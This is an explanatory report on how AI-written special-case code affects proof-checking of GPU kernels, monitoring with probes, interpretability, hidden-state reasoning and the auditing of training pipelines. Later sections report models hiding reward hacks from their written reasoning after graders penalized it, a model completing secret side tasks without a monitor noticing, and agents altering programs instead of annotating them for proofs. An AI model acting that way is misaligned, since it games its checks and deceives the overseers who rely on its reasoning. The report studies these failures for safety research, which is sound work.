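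A machine-checked proof leaves less to trust. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, had AI agents prove kernels correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their system works as follows:

1. Before any kernel arrives, people define in Lean what each GPU instruction does, and compare the definitions with measurements on a real chip.
2. A fixed program translates the kernel into these definitions. No AI model takes part in this step, so a model can't quietly change the kernel's meaning.
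3. Lean checks that no thread can write to a piece of memory while another thread is using it.
4. An agent divides the kernel into manageable pieces, such as the body of a loop, and proves that the pieces together do the same as the whole kernel.
5. Agents prove that the pieces compute the same function as a PyTorch program.

An agent can make any number of mistakes in the last two steps, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap. The more wrong kernels an agent generates, the more likely one is to pass a weak test, but no number of attempts will produce a valid proof that a wrong kernel meets a correct specification, provided that Lean and the definitions are sound.

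The third step catches a kind of bug that tests often miss. In one 300-line matrix kernel, 32 threads copy part of each matrix into shared memory, multiply, and then copy the next part. A barrier instruction makes every thread wait until all the others have finished reading. Without it, a fast thread can overwrite data that a slow one still needs. On a particular chip, the threads may always finish in a safe order, so the kernel passes every test even without the barrier. LARK finds two threads that could collide and shows where the barrier should go.

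Zhang and colleagues tested whether LARK would accept faulty kernels by making single changes to correct ones, such as replacing a minus sign with a plus or removing a barrier. LARK rejected all 42 faulty kernels. They then tried ten kernels from libraries that people use. LARK proved nine correct and rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel in which one thread reads a number that another may be writing. The kernel discards that number, so the bug is harmless and no comparison of outputs could reveal it. But the researchers had adapted the kernels first, and nine of the ten differed slightly from the originals, for example in the size of an index, so the proofs apply to the adapted versions.

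Proofs cost more than kernels. Claude Opus 5.5 proved five fused kernels, including an attention kernel, averaging 107 million input tokens and 1.7 million output tokens per proof. Most of the input is probably the same text resent at every turn, which is cheap, so we assume $1 per million input tokens. At the $50 per million output tokens assumed earlier, a proof costs about $194, compared with up to $12 for one of Costa and colleagues' matrix kernels.

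That is still far less than the $10,000 for human checking in the break-even examples. At these prices, the proof costs 16 times as much as the kernel, but a 2% saving over six months pays for both once the yearly computing bill reaches about $21,000. With human checking, the bill had to be about $1 million.

Many of the fastest kernels still can't be verified. LARK does not support 8-bit numbers, the 16-bit format most common in training, or instructions that run in the background. DeepSeek-V3 relies on 8-bit arithmetic, and FlashAttention-3 got much of its speed on the H100 from background instructions. RACER can handle some patterns of background copying, but not all. Zhang and colleagues expect to add the missing features one at a time, and each requires new definitions or proof tools. Meanwhile, a company that insists on proofs may have to give up some speed, as Costa and colleagues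 found when they first required their kernels to pass Volta.

LARK's proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so a kernel can have a valid proof and still lose too much accuracy to rounding. Testers still need to check that numerical error stays within a tolerance, but they no longer need that test to catch mistakes in logic. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes an attempt to extend proofs to floating-point arithmetic.

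LARK's imaginary GPU also has unlimited memory, so LARK doesn't detect writes past the end of an array, though other tools can. *ProofWright* (2025) used AI to prove that 74% of the AI-written kernels for a set of basic tasks were free of memory errors and clashes between threads, taking about three minutes per kernel. ProofWright could prove that a kernel computes the right function only for some simple operations that treat each number separately. A year later, LARK could do this for fused attention, so the range of provable kernels is growing quickly.

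### Checking code that nobody reads

Most software has no exact mathematical specification, but it may have a good set of tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, the developer of the JavaScript runner Bun, described how Claude helped translate about 535,000 lines of it from the language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 134 eight-hour days to read that much code once.

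A test suite makes a program translated into another language much easier to check. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs, so they can run on both the original Zig version and the Rust version. An agent can translate a part, run the tests, and fix whatever fails. The tests also cover many past bugs that the translation would otherwise probably reintroduce.

The tests do not prove that the two versions behave the same, and the new version may differ in uses of Bun that no test covers. One advantage of a translation over an optimization is that the old program is still available as a reference for untested inputs. Engineers can run both versions on real programs and investigate any difference.

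Mathematics now has a much larger example of checking without reading. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. At 500 lines an hour, reading it would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

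They could do this because Lean's checker is a fairly small program that applies fixed rules to each step, so a longer proof only takes longer to check. People mainly have to confirm that the final theorem, which takes only a few lines to state, is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and that the checker works. Five days later, a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, less than half a percent of the original length. So a huge machine-written proof may contain a lot of unnecessary material, and people who want to understand the result can ask for a shorter proof once they know it is true.

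The same method would let engineers trust a kernel full of strange tricks without understanding any of them. More complicated code needn't be harder to verify for the person who relies on it, as long as an agent can still find the proof, though that gets harder as the code gets more complicated. On two of the twelve basic kernels, every model that Zhang and colleagues tried failed to find a proof for either kind of NVIDIA code. Nothing suggested that the kernels were wrong, but the proofs were too difficult for those models within the budget. A company could reject any kernel that its agents can't prove correct, which would favor designs that are easier to prove.

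### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

Mistakes like this happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues mention audits of Lean benchmarks that found theorems with missing conditions, simplified versions of the original problem, and theorems that were vacuously true. When researchers asked models to annotate a program for a proof, some changed the program instead. LARK guards against this by locking the theorem statement before agents see the kernel. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* likewise takes the required result from a trusted reference rather than from the new code. Both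 methods still depend on the reference, so if the PyTorch program contains a mistake, a verified kernel will reproduce it.

Kernels are unusually easy to specify because a few dozen standard operations account for nearly all the computation in a language model. Engineers can specify parts of a pipeline that filters training data, such as removing exact duplicates, but not what makes a page worth learning from. The trained model is much harder to specify. "This model behaves well" would have to cover every possible prompt, including ones where reasonable people disagree about the right answer, and nobody knows how to write that as an exact statement. Without such a statement, Lean can't check a proof that the model behaves well, however cheap the agents that write proofs become.

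Engineers can still prove useful things about the code around a model. Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices, and its harness must never send a payment above $1,000 without a person's approval. Because that rule is exact, engineers could prove that the harness follows it whatever the model writes, though the agent could still pay a hundred fraudulent invoices of $900 each.

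## Does special-casing make trained models harder to interpret?

Researchers can usually interpret a trained model without studying its kernels, by loading the weights into slow, unfused code that computes the same function apart from rounding. Rounding differences may keep this code from generating the same reply as the original system, but researchers can run the recorded reply through it and should see nearly the same internal states that produced the reply.

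Special-cased kernels therefore do little harm to research on a finished model, but they cause more trouble for a company that wants to read internal states while the model serves users.

### Monitoring live traffic

A company can monitor a model with probes, small classifiers that read its activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total is too high. It can flag a harmful request before the model generates any text. Google already uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini, according to *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026).

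Fused code can give a probe the wrong numbers. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which many probes read. For Llama-type models, vLLM postpones this addition to fuse it with the start of the next layer. The layer returns the old total and the new result separately, and an ordinary monitoring tool would pick up only the new result. If the old total is 10 and the new result is 0.5, the probe should get 10.5 but gets 0.5, with no error message. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that does the addition itself. The library supports only vLLM 0.28 because it relies on undocumented parts of vLLM.

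Most internal values are still easy to reach. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) read values at many points inside a small Qwen model while it ran on vLLM, and most readings left its output exactly the same. Reading the queries and keys changed the 16-bit output slightly, because the compiler could no longer fuse the steps around them. They couldn't read the attention scores, because FlashAttention never stores them.

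Blum and colleagues recovered the scores by changing the attention kernel. Their version uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, then saves only the weights above a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, at most 100 earlier tokens can qualify for each token, even in a text of 16,000. This reduced the server's throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for computing the scores a second time. On a $5 million yearly computing bill, making up for the lost throughput would cost about $270,000 instead of $1.2 million. A monitor that needs very few scores can add even less overhead. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) leaves the fused kernel unchanged and recomputes part of a single attention map, which adds a negligible amount.

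The monitoring kernel is a special case too, and a company with many attention kernels may need a monitoring version of each. Agents could write these cheaply, since the specification is exact: return the usual output plus every score above the threshold. But someone has to ask for them, and a company that installs a faster kernel before its monitoring version is ready won't be able to see the scores in the meantime.

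### Low-precision numbers

Low-precision formats slightly change the function a model computes. To see whether this matters for interpretability, we need a way to identify what the model's activations represent. Single neurons are often a poor guide because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from as few "features" as possible. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and there are usually many more features than neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has learned three features: French (1, 0), law (0, 1) and French law (0.6, 0.8). To rebuild the activations (3, 4), it would use five units of French law, because three units of French plus four of law give the same result but take two features instead of one. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts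 that activate it most strongly. The method assumes that concepts correspond to directions that add up, and each autoencoder is trained on one layer of one model.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while keeping an autoencoder fixed. A feature "survived" if its activity after rounding correlated above 0.9 with its activity before rounding on the same text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

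| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text better than before, yet nearly a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. A company that checked only perplexity would miss this. No feature fell below a correlation of 0.5 until 5 bits, so the features had degraded but not disappeared. Strong features held up far better than weak ones. At 6 bits, 92% of the quarter with the highest peak activity survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest.

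Duan used simple rounding on two small models, and companies often use more careful methods, so the percentages may not carry over. A fairly simple remedy is to put the rounded weights, not the originals, into the slow reference code and train a new autoencoder if the old one no longer fits. But a company that serves one model in four formats may then need an autoencoder for each.

Running an autoencoder on live traffic slows the model. In Blum and colleagues' tests, an autoencoder on one layer increased the time per token by 2.6 to 9.1%, and autoencoders on five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8%.

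### Tools that assume an architecture

Changes to a model's design can make interpretation more difficult, because some interpretability tools only work on certain designs. For example, researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features combine to produce an answer. They developed it for transformers, whose layers alternate between attention and a feed-forward step.

For each prompt, the method replaces every feed-forward step with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the step's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. An error term corrects whatever the transcoder gets wrong (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). The method also freezes the attention pattern, so one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the link between them. In the bank's lending model, if a "missed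 payments" feature has an activation of 2 and its link to a "refuse" feature has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the "refuse" feature.

Tracing one prompt takes from a few seconds to a minute or two on models of up to 14 billion weights. But someone still has to interpret the resulting graph, as human experts did in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Because the method freezes attention, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to certain words. A model without attention or feed-forward steps would need a different method.

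Recurrent models are the best test so far. They compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state, so long texts take less computation. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three interpretability tools developed for transformers on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, and most of the tools worked. In one test, they trained models to answer wrongly whenever a prompt mentioned "Bob". Probes could still find the right answer in Mamba's activations, as they could in a similar transformer's. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to change a model's behavior, often had a somewhat weaker effect.

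These tools carried over because they read the residual stream, which both designs have. Tools built around attention do not transfer directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, lists basic open questions about recurrent models, such as how they store information in their state and how to trace causes from one update to the next. The fixed-size state may also make features harder to separate. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi, 2026) found that a small Mamba model packed unrelated formatting oddities into "junk drawer" neurons, while a small transformer kept them apart. The comparison covered only one pair of models, with 130 million and 70 million weights.

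Researchers do build interpretability tools for new architectures, but after a delay. *WriteSAE* (2026) adapts sparse autoencoders to recurrent state, and *The Key Handoff* (2026) studies how hybrid models, which mix recurrent layers with attention, retrieve information. If automated architecture search gave every company its own irregular layout, the tools might need some adaptation for each one, though this could be easy when the parts are familiar. Blum and colleagues chose the reading points for each new architecture by hand and found it fairly straightforward.

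Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, save computation and also seem to be easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared them with ordinary models, using 12 models in total, by trying to detect 58 concepts from single neurons. Neurons inside experts were better detectors, especially in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, gave cleaner results than Mixtral, which uses 25%. DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 3%, was too large for the researchers to test.

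The comparison may favor the experts, because the researchers took the best result from any expert in any layer, and a mixture-of-experts model offers many more candidates. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a preliminary analysis of 23 prompts in which a few experts had most of the influence on the answer, though the results suggest that neurons within an expert may still mix concepts. Even so, this is some evidence that a more elaborate, efficient design need not be harder to understand.

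### What do many fine-tunes cost an interpreter?

If cheap AI labor is used to fine-tune one base model into forty specialized models, a researcher may only need to explain what fine-tuning changed in each one, instead of starting from scratch.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It gives each feature one direction in the base model and one in the fine-tuned model. If the base direction has zero length, the feature should be new to the fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this test can fail. Training can shrink the base direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature, or a concept can appear new when the base model already represents it through a combination of other features.

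Narrow fine-tunes, the kind that special-casing would multiply, were hard to analyze with early crosscoders because they change so little in the model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the directions that differ between the original and fine-tuned models. In tests on ten models with known changes, such as training on false facts, it reliably found directions that caused the new behavior, and it did about as well as methods that don't use autoencoders. Researchers can also sometimes reuse their tools after fine-tuning. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), autoencoders trained on a 7-billion-weight base model worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

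Running the models costs little. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations per comparison. At the $1 per million input tokens assumed earlier, running two models on that many tokens costs $200, or $8,000 for forty specialists, not counting the crosscoders' own training. But if a researcher who costs $1 million a year spends a week on each comparison, the labor costs about $770,000. Comparing every pair of specialists would add another 780 comparisons.

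Merging the specialists, as DeepSeek does, leaves only one model to explain but makes the changes harder to separate. A company that keeps the specialists can still study them individually, but it can't assume that the merged model learned each skill the way its specialist did.

### Reasoning without text

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, is the easiest evidence to read. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much computing in one step, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. People and monitoring programs can read them too, without special tools.

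In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), called this opportunity fragile and admitted that some misbehavior would escape a monitor. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the lead author described a move to architectures that reason in hidden states as "probably most worrying".

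A reasoning model can skip the text by feeding its final activations back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token. This can pass on far more information, since one token out of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768. It also saves computing. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports that a small model that reasoned in text used about 30 tokens per math problem and got 59% right, while a version with hidden reasoning used 13 and got 56%. Fused kernels also skip intermediate results, but people rarely need to read those.

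This is a general change in design, so cheap labor for special-casing isn't its main cause. But it comes from the same wish to get more out of each chip, and it could remove more readable evidence than any number of kernels.

The issue became urgent in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, 2026) calls the technique "recurrent depth", which usually means running the same layers several times before producing a token. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper.

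Pachocki also co-wrote OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which appeared in November. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control the content of their written reasoning. Better base models and some architectural changes improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a similar trend in tests of unreleased models. Developers may be able to counter this trend, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training for readable reasoning improved monitoring, though further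 training might undo the gain.

Hidden reasoning can sometimes be read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave a small model a problem that asks how long three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus take. When they converted its hidden steps into the nearest words, they found 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two correct intermediate results and the answer. They could recover a complete expected solution for up to 65 to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. Without knowing the solution in advance, they could extract and confirm a line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, a serious gap because a monitor has to explain failures.

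In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tried to detect when models relied on a hint in the prompt. Their success depended more on the task and on access to internal states than on whether the reasoning was written or hidden. A probe on the answer's activations was the most consistent detector.

These results come from models with around a billion weights or fewer that had learned to imitate written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their hidden steps resemble written ones. A large model that develops hidden reasoning through reinforcement learning would be under less pressure to use steps that people recognize. Monitoring it would also require probes inside the serving code, so outsiders who see only the text couldn't monitor its reasoning.

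### Can cheap labor pay for interpretation?

AI can do some of the work of interpreting a model. Herbst and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label hundreds of experts from the texts on which each had the most effect. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes rules for role-playing games. A second run of Gemini then used each label to try to separate ten texts that had activated the expert from ten that hadn't. Most labels got an F1 score above 0.8. Finding eight of the ten activating texts and wrongly including two others would score 0.8, but choosing all twenty would score 0.67, so 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds.

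The researchers also tested 30 experts on new prompts written to fit their labels. The matching expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the predicted word, and the model didn't use it at all for 80% of prompts meant for other experts. This is better evidence because it tests what the experts do in new situations.

Explanations of how parts work together are harder to grade. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an automated system seemed to match human experts on six published circuits, but the experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete, and the model may have remembered the published answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) addresses this by including small transformers built from known programs, so the right explanation for those is certain.

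Nobody has such an answer key for a large model, and Lean can't check explanations. As with kernels, a weak test will accept some wrong explanations. Cheap labor could still cut the cost of comparing forty specialists from $770,000 to a small fraction of that, but people would have to decide how much to trust the results.

### Models designed to be readable

Another option is to train models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had few connections. They then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance on a simple task. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing only that part from the full model severely damaged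 performance on the task, which showed that the model depended on it.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers could explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. OpenAI also trained "bridges", linear maps that translate between a sparse model and an existing dense one. These might help researchers explain models already in use.

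Sparse models waste a lot of computing on current chips. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with a million useful weights has matrices with a billion entries. A GPU's matrix units multiply whole tiles, including the zeros, so an ordinary kernel does about a thousand times as much arithmetic as necessary. Because the zeros stay in the same places after training, agents could write kernels for one model's exact pattern that skip many of the zeros. Scattered weights are slow to fetch from memory, so these kernels wouldn't recover the whole thousandfold loss, but they would make a readable model more efficient to run, using code that fits only that model.

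## Can people still audit how a system was built?

Even a readable model doesn't show where its training data came from or whether somebody changed a grader halfway through training. Auditors often struggled to establish these facts well before AI agents could write software.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) describes the problem. Technical debt is the future work that engineers create when they choose a quick solution over a clean one. In machine learning, some of it comes from entanglement. A trained model mixes all its inputs, so a change to one alters how the model uses the rest. The paper summarizes this as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose the bank's lending model uses income and savings, which tend to rise together. If the bank drops savings, retraining will probably give income more weight. An applicant with a high income and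 heavy debts may then get a loan that the old model would have refused.

Glue code converts data into and out of the form that a general-purpose package requires. If the bank buys a package that accepts only numbers between 0 and 1, its engineers have to rescale every income and decide what to do when one is missing. Sculley and colleagues thought a mature system might end up as at least 95% glue code, with machine learning code making up the rest.

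A pipeline jungle grows when engineers keep adding steps that collect, join and filter data. One team at the bank might add a column with the average default rate near each applicant's home, and another team might later delete all postcodes. An auditor who searched the final table would find no postcodes, even though the model still receives information derived from them.

Sculley and colleagues also warned about experiments that engineers add as conditional branches and never remove. They cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code of this kind. Special cases are conditional branches too, so cheap AI labor could add a lot of this technical debt. But it could also reduce glue code. Sculley and colleagues suggested that writing a clean solution for one system may cost less than wrapping a general package, and agents make that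 option affordable more often.

### Does AI-written code add to the debt?

Researchers can measure the use of coding agents because many programmers publish their code, with its full history, on GitHub. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 projects there and estimated that 22 to 29% had adopted coding agents.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, followed 518 open-source projects before and after an agent's first contribution, usually in the spring or summer of 2025. They compared each project with similar ones that had not adopted agents. If complexity rose by 50% among adopters and 10% among the others, they would attribute the difference to the agents.

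Their measure of complexity, cognitive complexity, counts the conditions and loops a reader has to keep track of, and gives more weight to nested ones. Three "if" statements in a row score 3, but three nested inside each other score 6 (1 + 2 + 3).

| Change after adoption | Agents were the first AI tool (401 projects) | AI code editors came first (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +3%* |
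| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +18% | +19%* |
| Duplicated lines, as a share of all lines | +8%* | −1%* |
| Comments, as a share of all lines | +4%* | +22% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

So agents made the code more complex without much copying and pasting. In projects that already used AI editors, complexity rose even though the pace of work hardly changed. However, complexity in those projects had begun to diverge from the comparison group two months before the agents arrived, which weakens the estimates.

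The effect may depend on how a team uses its agents. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked which of the same projects stored instructions for AI tools alongside the code, such as a file of coding standards. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and 27% in those with them. Teams that write instructions may be more careful anyway, so the files may not have caused the difference. Teams also tend to neglect the files. In a separate set of company projects, 74% of them had never changed after teams added them.

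Larger structures seem to have held up better. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) looked for architectural flaws in 151 Java projects, about half of which had adopted agents. A typical flaw is a circular dependency, where two parts of a program each need the other. Within six months of adoption, the amount of code had grown by 12.8% relative to the comparison group, but the number of flaws had barely changed (+1.1%, well within the noise). Flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there were more lines. An auditor therefore has more code to read, with more conditions in each function, but there is no sign yet that the overall design is more tangled.

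Few of these projects resemble an AI company's training pipeline, and most of the agents date from 2025. Current models may write simpler code, especially when asked. Anthropic's engineers spend time simplifying what Claude writes, and Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule partly because people could read it. The 22% rise in comments is also encouraging, though it doesn't show whether the comments are accurate.

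An auditor can get through complex code if somebody at the company understands it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterward, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Within the AI group, those who asked for explanations kept most of what they learned, while those who handed over all the coding learned little. The experiment tested people on something new to them, so it is weaker evidence about engineers who have maintained a system for years. But an engineer who has an agent write a special case for a new chip is also working on something new, and may not be able to tell an auditor why the code was written that way.

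### A training accident at Google

In October 2026, Google disclosed a mistake in how it had graded a model during training. The grader was meant to penalize shortcuts, or reward hacks, such as code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. The grade should have depended only on the solution, but it also depended on the model's written reasoning. This encouraged the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, because an attempt that openly planned one was more likely to lose points than an attempt that took the same shortcut without mentioning it.

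Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's figures. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those with some mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. The 61% figure counts words, so it can fall much faster than the number of shortcuts that get a mention. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement while silent shortcuts quadrupled.

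In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The figures come from an analysis of an existing run, so Google had kept enough data to reconstruct what happened. The published passage describes the damage but not how anyone noticed the mistake. An outsider who wanted to check the account would need several kinds of record:

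| Google's claim | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| The penalty covered the reasoning by mistake | The exact text that reached the grader, and the history of the code that prepared it |
| Silent shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Attempts from the start and end of the run, and the rule for recognizing a shortcut |
| The penalty caused the change | Settings and results of both runs |
| The run was not part of any production model | A list of all models and datasets that came from the run |

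The last claim is probably the hardest for outsiders to check. A model can influence a later one without sharing any weights if the company trains the later model on the earlier one's answers.

### Similar mistakes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Other companies have made almost the same mistake in models they later released. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error let the grading code read Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes were limited to operating software through a screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of customers in April. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

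Anthropic does not know whether this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning much. One test measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. With long written reasoning, earlier models almost never succeeded and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, but the rate might have risen anyway because the model is more capable. Anthropic also trains new models on transcripts from older ones, and this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A full audit of Mythos Preview would therefore have to cover the earlier models in that chain too.

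*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes an earlier, separate error of this kind at Anthropic (CoT is short for chain of thought). It affected less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all, though it calls this wild speculation. If this is right, the cause was the kind of special-case work that cheap labor would multiply.

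OpenAI built a system to automatically detect when a model's reasoning was accidentally graded, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made this mistake too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a general measure of how well people can monitor the model stayed about the same.

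Redwood mostly agreed but described a kind of damage that these tests could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing anything OpenAI measured. Whether so few examples would be enough depends partly on how much reinforcement learning the model went through, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood judged that the published evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. The review did improve the public record, because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

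### Where special cases make an audit expensive

An auditor looking for such mistakes would start with an inventory of every dataset, filter, grader, environment, model and kernel that went into the system, with a record of who or what last changed each one. AI agents can make that record easier to compile. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that they leave visible traces, such as a line naming the agent as co-author of a change, so researchers can now identify AI-written code on a large scale. But simple autocomplete leaves no such trace, and a company can turn off the co-author lines.

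Nobody can read every training episode, so the auditor takes a sample. Redwood argued that inspecting 100 random examples of what the grader received would probably have exposed Anthropic's 8% error, provided the inspector knew that reasoning should not be there. The arithmetic supports this, but it gets much worse for rarer errors:

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
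|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

Special cases produce rare errors, because a mistake in one environment out of 10,000 affects only the episodes from that environment. An auditor with a complete list of the environments can do better than random sampling by checking one episode from each. At five minutes per environment, a person would need about 830 hours, which would cost about $417,000 at $500 an hour. If an AI reviewer reads 20,000 tokens per environment at $1 per million tokens, the same job costs $200.

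A shared tool would make most of this unnecessary. If every environment has to send its results to the grader through one piece of code that removes the reasoning, the auditor can inspect that code and confirm that no environment bypasses it. Redwood also suggested an automatic test that replaces the reasoning in an episode, keeps the answer the same, and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader can probably see the reasoning. Redwood estimated that Anthropic could have noticed the problem with a few hours of work and built a fairly reliable process to prevent it in about two person-weeks, or $38,000 at the salary used earlier.

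Auditors can also reproduce a step from the records. To check that the bank removed postcodes from its training data, an auditor could run the filter on the original data and compare the output with the stored training set. This works only if the bank has kept the original data and the exact version of the filter. If the filter uses a language model to decide what to keep, the auditor also needs the same version of that model, which its provider may have withdrawn. If the data went through ten filters in sequence, the auditor has to run the right version of each in the right order, or the outputs will not match.

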